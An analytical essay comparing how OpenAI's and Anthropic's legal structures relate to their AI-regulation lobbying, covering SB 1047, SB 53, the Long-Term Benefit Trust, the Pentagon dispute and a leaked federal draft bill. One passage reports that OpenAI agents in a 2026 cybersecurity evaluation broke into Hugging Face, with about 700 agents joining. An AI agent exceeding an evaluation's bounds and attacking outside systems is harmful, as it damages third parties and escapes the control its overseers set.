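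Unusual legal forms may even make this problem worse. An AI developer that pays its staff in shares makes some of them very rich, and their wealth depends on the company's success. If a charter then stopped the company from fighting a rule, its executives would have the motive and the money to fight it themselves. OpenAI's conversion removed the profit caps, which raised the maximum value of its staff's shares. The conversion can't explain why Leading the Future exists, though, because donors launched the group two months earlier.

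### Separating the change of form from everything else

The public record does not show OpenAI becoming more hostile to costly safety rules after October 2025, when profit gained legal weight in its lobbying decisions. We would expect such a change if legal form strongly affected lobbying.

| Date | Measure | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU AI Act | General-purpose models should not count as high-risk by default |
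| May 2023 | US Senate hearing | License the most powerful systems |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| March 2025 | White House consultation | Protect cooperating developers from state laws |
| August 2025 | SB 53 | Accept federal or EU commitments as compliance |
| *October 2025* | *Conversion to a PBC* | |
| December 2025 | Amended RAISE Act | Welcomed |
| April 2026 | Illinois SB 3444 | Supported a limit on developers' liability |
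| September 2026 | National rules | Should be mandatory |

OpenAI's lobbying changed most between May 2023 and March 2025, when the company went from proposing federal licences to seeking protection from state laws. Its legal form stayed the same, so something else must have caused the change.

OpenAI's growth may well explain a change in its lobbying. The company was worth $29 billion in early 2023, $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion at the conversion. A rule that reduced its value by 1% would have cost its owners $290 million in early 2023 and $5 billion at the conversion. Even if its leaders' concern for the public stayed the same, the growing cost alone could have turned them against a rule they had once supported.

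New policy staff explain less of the change in OpenAI's lobbying. Lehane signed the March 2025 submission and still ran policy in September 2026, so a change of policy chief can't explain how the company's lobbying differed between those dates. Kwon had also argued for federal over state rules in 2024, before Lehane's submission. The new administration probably mattered more. A president who disliked AI regulation gave OpenAI a chance to escape state rules without accepting strict federal ones, which would have tempted any AI company.

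The 2026 safety incidents make the period after the conversion especially hard to interpret. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Lehane's call for mandatory rules came in September. OpenAI may have learned from the incidents how serious the danger was, or it may have expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence it. Either explanation would also apply to a conventional corporation.

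The bills also became milder. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 under nonprofit control and welcomed the amended RAISE Act as a PBC, but it might have taken the same positions if the bills had arrived in the opposite order. The conversion was also only partial, because the nonprofit still appoints the board. With so many other changes, about eleven months of lobbying can't show whether the new form made OpenAI's lobbying better or worse.

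The years before the conversion are more informative. For six years OpenAI had a rule that put its mission above profit and a board that investors could not vote out, yet its lobbying looked much like that of Microsoft and Google. This is fairly strong evidence that nonprofit control doesn't by itself produce distinctive lobbying, but weaker evidence about what a determined nonprofit board could achieve. No public record appears to show the directors approving, changing or discussing the SB 1047 letter, so they may have agreed with it or left lobbying to the executives.

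## Anthropic's benefit trust and its lobbying up to the stock-market listing

Unlike OpenAI's rules before its conversion, Anthropic's charter does not put the mission ahead of profit, yet Anthropic has supported more safety rules than OpenAI. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Before the sale, it had to publish a detailed account of who controls it.

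### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing US companies must make before they first sell stock to the public, gives its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that being a PBC gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

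In 2023 Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of the directors who would use that flexibility. The listing added a special share for the founders.

| Share class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
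| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share of the vote, it follows the public's votes. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

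The Trust had four trustees and an empty seat when Anthropic filed to go public. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The original trustees included an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government post.

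According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The full terms were hard to check before the listing because the agreement governing the Trust was not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

Anthropic's founders have a large financial stake in how the company is regulated. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a rule that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost each founder about $200 million. Each has pledged to donate 80% of the equity. If they keep the pledge, each founder's personal loss would fall to about $40 million, and the causes they support would bear the rest. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

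### Whether the Trust or the board reviews lobbying

Nothing public appears to give the Trust a role in lobbying. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company, but their influence comes mainly from choosing directors.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Both accounts could be right. Anthropic must warn the Trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares, and loops infers that this gives the Trust's directors time to block them. The known examples do not include sending a draft bill to Congress.

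The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story). Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether this committee looks at lobbying. This is a significant gap because board oversight was the one feature in the five-state study that seemed to bring companies' lobbying closer to their stated values.

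### What Anthropic told investors about its politics

In its S-1, Anthropic describes its own advocacy as a risk to the business. It warns that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The examples include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas. Anthropic also said it had backed political groups and expected to continue.

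Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these documents, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how large the harm is. But Anthropic already had several conflicts with the government. It was fighting the Pentagon in court, faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and thought that recent export controls on its models might return. Its advocacy did not necessarily cause all of these conflicts.

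### The SB 1047 letters

Anthropic wrote two letters about SB 1047, the strict California bill of 2024. In the first, dated 23 July, it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It asked them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to penalise most failings in a developer's safety practices only if they had caused a catastrophe or created an imminent risk of one. Courts would then consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer was liable.

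Legislators made some of these changes. On 21 August, the day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still had concerns.

Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047. That fairly describes Anthropic's view of the original text, but it leaves out the July offer of support and the second letter.

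The July requests would all have reduced developers' legal exposure, so a company interested only in profit would have made them too. The August letter is better evidence of another motive. The bill had not yet passed, it would have applied to Anthropic, and the company had already won its main concessions. A company interested only in profit could have stayed quiet and let its competitors try to defeat the bill. However, Anthropic had followed its own published safety policy since 2023, so the bill would have required fewer changes from it than from some competitors. The letter was also so hedged that Anthropic risked little by sending it.

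### The moratorium and SB 53

Anthropic took a firmer stand in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard, which could replace state laws.

Of Anthropic's positions on legislation in 2024 and 2025, its opposition to the moratorium probably had the largest expected downside for the company. The moratorium would have protected every developer from a decade of state rules that nobody had written yet. A company that wants rules to burden its competitors needs to know what those rules will be, and Anthropic could not know. It also took the position nearly a month before the Senate rejected the moratorium, when the proposal still had a real chance of passing.

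Anthropic gave up much less by endorsing SB 53 on 8 September 2025, since the bill mainly required disclosures that the leading developers already made. Anthropic said so in its announcement and argued that, without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure as their models became more powerful. This is a reasonable public argument for the bill and also a commercial one, because the law would stop Anthropic's competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less.

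### Gifts to Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, and reportedly gave another $20 million later. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, that Amodei had also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. Greg Brockman's donations were likewise his own and not OpenAI's.

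The corporate gifts are large for political spending but small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, so $40 million is a little over five hours of sales. The risk of retaliation was more serious than the expense. The gifts helped candidates whom the president's allies in the industry were spending heavily to defeat, and Anthropic depended on the administration for contracts and export permissions.

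Besides earning goodwill, the gifts increased the chance of regulation in general, which a company would want if it was sincerely worried about AI or if it expected to cope with regulation better than its competitors. Supporting candidates doesn't commit a company to any particular bill, so the gifts aren't evidence for one motive over the other.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic faced far greater consequences for refusing to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

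The courts have disagreed about the designation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

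Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was signed in 2025 and worth up to $200 million, but the label was more serious. Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms or looked for wording acceptable to both sides. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of Trump's order and said that the agreement contained similar limits.

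Anthropic's stand is the strongest evidence that its leaders will give up money for their principles, although it may also have attracted customers and staff who admired it. It is less useful as evidence about lobbying, because Anthropic was defending its right to set limits on a customer, and a company can do that while resisting government limits on itself.

### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is a rare chance to compare what a company asks for in private with what it supports in public.

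The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act, based on the account in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and on Hashim's criticism.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce, by order |
| Risk required | Foreseeable and imminent, above a set level of harm, and from one of three causes | Imminent catastrophic risk |
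| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence to assess the largest developers |
| State rules it would displace | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, plus orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |

#### The threshold for blocking a model

The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

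Anthropic took these numbers from California's SB 53, as its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, pointed out in a public reply. But that law uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose. A high threshold does less harm there than in an emergency power, where it decides whether anyone may act. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and accepts that the thresholds were always a compromise with industry. He argues that safety advocates no longer need to settle for them, because incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face have strengthened the advocates' position.

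#### The court's role

Under the draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

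Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to existing emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. The comparison has some merit, since US labour officials already go to court to stop imminent dangers at work, and a judge can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz answers that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, while a mistake with advanced AI could be irreversible. He would let the government stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

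The August ruling on the Pentagon dispute gave Anthropic good reason to fear a government that could switch off its products at will. But the FRONTIER Act limits this power, because its suspensions expire unless the government renews them.

Anthropic's financial interest is easier to see. The earlier example of a 90-day suspension assumed that a developer lost half of its revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would cost

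$16.8 billion × 0.5 × 90 / 92 = $8.2 billion

The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc. Cimino said it would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to Anthropic because the government had used export controls to restrict two of its models earlier in the year.

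#### The evaluators

The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Companies pay their financial auditors on similar terms, but accountants must be licensed and follow professional standards, and the draft requires neither for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

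This weakness would make the court procedure harder to use, because Commerce would need good evidence to persuade a judge, and much of what it knew about a model would come from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

#### The preemption clause

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would displace many of the same state rules, and both would leave child-safety laws in place. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

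Preemption also matters more when regulators can't update the rules. Anthropic's draft never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act limited its preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

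Cimino admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models. He also noted that the draft preserved state liability and whistleblower law, and that some members of Congress won't vote for a safety bill unless it limits other regulation.

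Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had supported overriding state safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". The draft doesn't seem to meet that condition. In a 2025 article, Amodei had seemed willing to accept less, since he would have let a federal transparency standard replace state laws.

#### Amodei's reply in December

Amodei discussed the draft on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language based on Anthropic's policy framework. Amodei, who had not read the draft himself, said the team went beyond this request by writing a complete document, and that its preemption language was too broad. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and promised to take part personally in state and federal lobbying over the following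 months.

If this account is accurate, the lobbying team gave Congress a complete draft law that the chief executive had not read. Amodei is also a director, so at least one board member had not read it, and the others seem unlikely to have studied it closely. The Trust's right to choose directors can't affect a lobbying position the directors never see.

The explanation is also convenient, because it presents an unpopular position as a drafting mistake. Broad preemption may have been an accident, but the limits on Commerce's power look deliberate. Cimino had defended the role of the courts and called the draft a translation of ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months.

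Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on developers' security, models that escape control and the automation of AI research. Some of these rules would cost Anthropic money. The draft would also have added duties compared with having no federal law. But it would mostly have given the government less power over Anthropic than the bill already before Congress would, so it fails the costly-position test.

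### Whether Anthropic wants rules that burden its rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by using fear of AI to get rules that would hurt smaller companies. He has since argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small firms and independent developers more heavily. EconoTimes reports that after Amodei's December remarks, social media users worried about a similar effect on open-source developers.

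The worry about open-source developers is plausible. A rule about shutting models down would be much harder to follow for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies, than for a company that sells access over the internet and can withdraw a model within minutes. Anthropic sells access and does not publish its leading models.

Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, and SB 53 contains one. He also said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He answered the charge about small firms better than the one about large competitors, since SB 53 does apply to those competitors.

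Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence against the charge than either reply. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would probably have asked for strict licensing, expensive evaluations and a regulator with broad powers, because Anthropic could afford to comply and many others could not. The draft would have made evaluations cheap for every company and made it difficult to block anyone's model. The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit the charge either, since Anthropic lost business and OpenAI gained some. The draft suggests that by October 2026 Anthropic was more concerned with protecting itself from the government than with using it against competitors.

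### Whether its positions changed as the listing approached

Anthropic began the listing process on 1 June 2026 by confidentially submitting a draft of its filing (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, it had backed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. By September, it was circulating the draft bill. The timing fits the idea that a coming share sale made it more cautious.

Other parts of the record don't fit. In 2026, when its listing was already approaching, Anthropic reportedly split from OpenAI and Google over Massachusetts' proposal for frequent outside evaluations. It also told investors that it would continue its advocacy, though a company seeking the highest possible share price might have promised to scale it back. And Anthropic opposed strong regulators well before the listing. Its July 2024 letter opposed a new state agency and most penalties before a catastrophe occurred, and the 2026 draft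 would similarly have restricted what officials could do in advance.

The conflict with the Trump administration explains the draft at least as well. Within eight months the government had banned Anthropic from federal work, labelled it a security risk and restricted exports of its models. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". The conflict and the listing preparations overlapped, and both gave Anthropic more reason to limit the government's power to block a model, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

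In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. According to Mowshowitz, its S-1 supported slowing down the most advanced AI work only if the whole industry did so. He thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The condition is defensible, because a single company's pause might achieve little if its competitors kept going, but it also means that Anthropic gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown unless everyone else agrees to one.

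### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments that Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

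The S-1 gives the complaint some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company told investors it would lose to its competitors without it. But the signed statement is more about how Anthropic develops AI than how it lobbies, and the signers had different reasons to criticise the company. They ranged from safety researchers, who tend to want stricter rules, to people who want AI to advance faster.

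Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement point by point. The closest it came to a reply was in December, when Amodei opposed a unilateral pause but said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes. He addressed the complaint about the dropped commitments, but not the charge that Anthropic is leading the race it warns about.

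### What best explains Anthropic's record

The Trust is a poor explanation for Anthropic's support of safety rules, because most of that support came before the Trust had much power. When Anthropic wrote its SB 1047 letters, the Trust could choose no more than two of the five directors. When the company endorsed SB 53, two of the five were Trust appointees. By October 2026 the Trust was entitled to fill four of seven seats, but one was empty, so its appointees were half of the sitting directors. loops notes that Amodei could break a tie. The Trust's formal power had grown considerably by the time Anthropic circulated its most criticised proposal.

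The founders' beliefs explain more. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan. If someone accepts the lower figure and thinks a law would reduce the danger by a thousandth, from 10% to 9.99%, then by their estimate the law would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, on average. That makes B in the first section's model so large that even a small concern for the public would outweigh most compliance costs. The founders held such views before they chose a legal form, which is a clear case of the selection effect. Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter before leaving, and Jack Clark, another founder, ran Anthropic's policy work when it endorsed SB 53.

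The leaked draft is harder to explain this way. People who feared extinction would normally want an emergency power that is easy to use. They might still restrict it if they also feared an abusive government, and a court found that the government had recently retaliated against Anthropic's founders. But restricting the power was also in their commercial interest.

Anthropic's brand can also explain much of this record. A reputation for caution helps the company sell to risk-averse businesses and recruit researchers who worry about AI. A company protecting that reputation would support popular safety bills in public and ask for softer terms in private, and critics think they found roughly that in October. Brand explains the Pentagon dispute less well, because the company accepted a government label that could drive away those same risk-averse customers.

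Employees may also influence Anthropic's lobbying, since the company can't easily replace its researchers and many joined because of its stated concern for safety. There is no public record of them forcing a change in its lobbying, the way Disney's employees did at their company. Anthropic's employees also own stock, so a costly rule would reduce their wealth.

The founders' beliefs best explain Anthropic's positions up to the Pentagon dispute, and self-protection best explains much of the draft. Legal form probably matters mainly because it keeps the founders in charge. PBC status lets them spend money on their beliefs, and the Class F share stops the public shareholders who arrived in November from outvoting them.

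Even without votes, investors could still influence Anthropic's lobbying. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand. Anthropic will have to pay the difference from revenue or raise more money, and both will be easier if no government can suspend its newest model.
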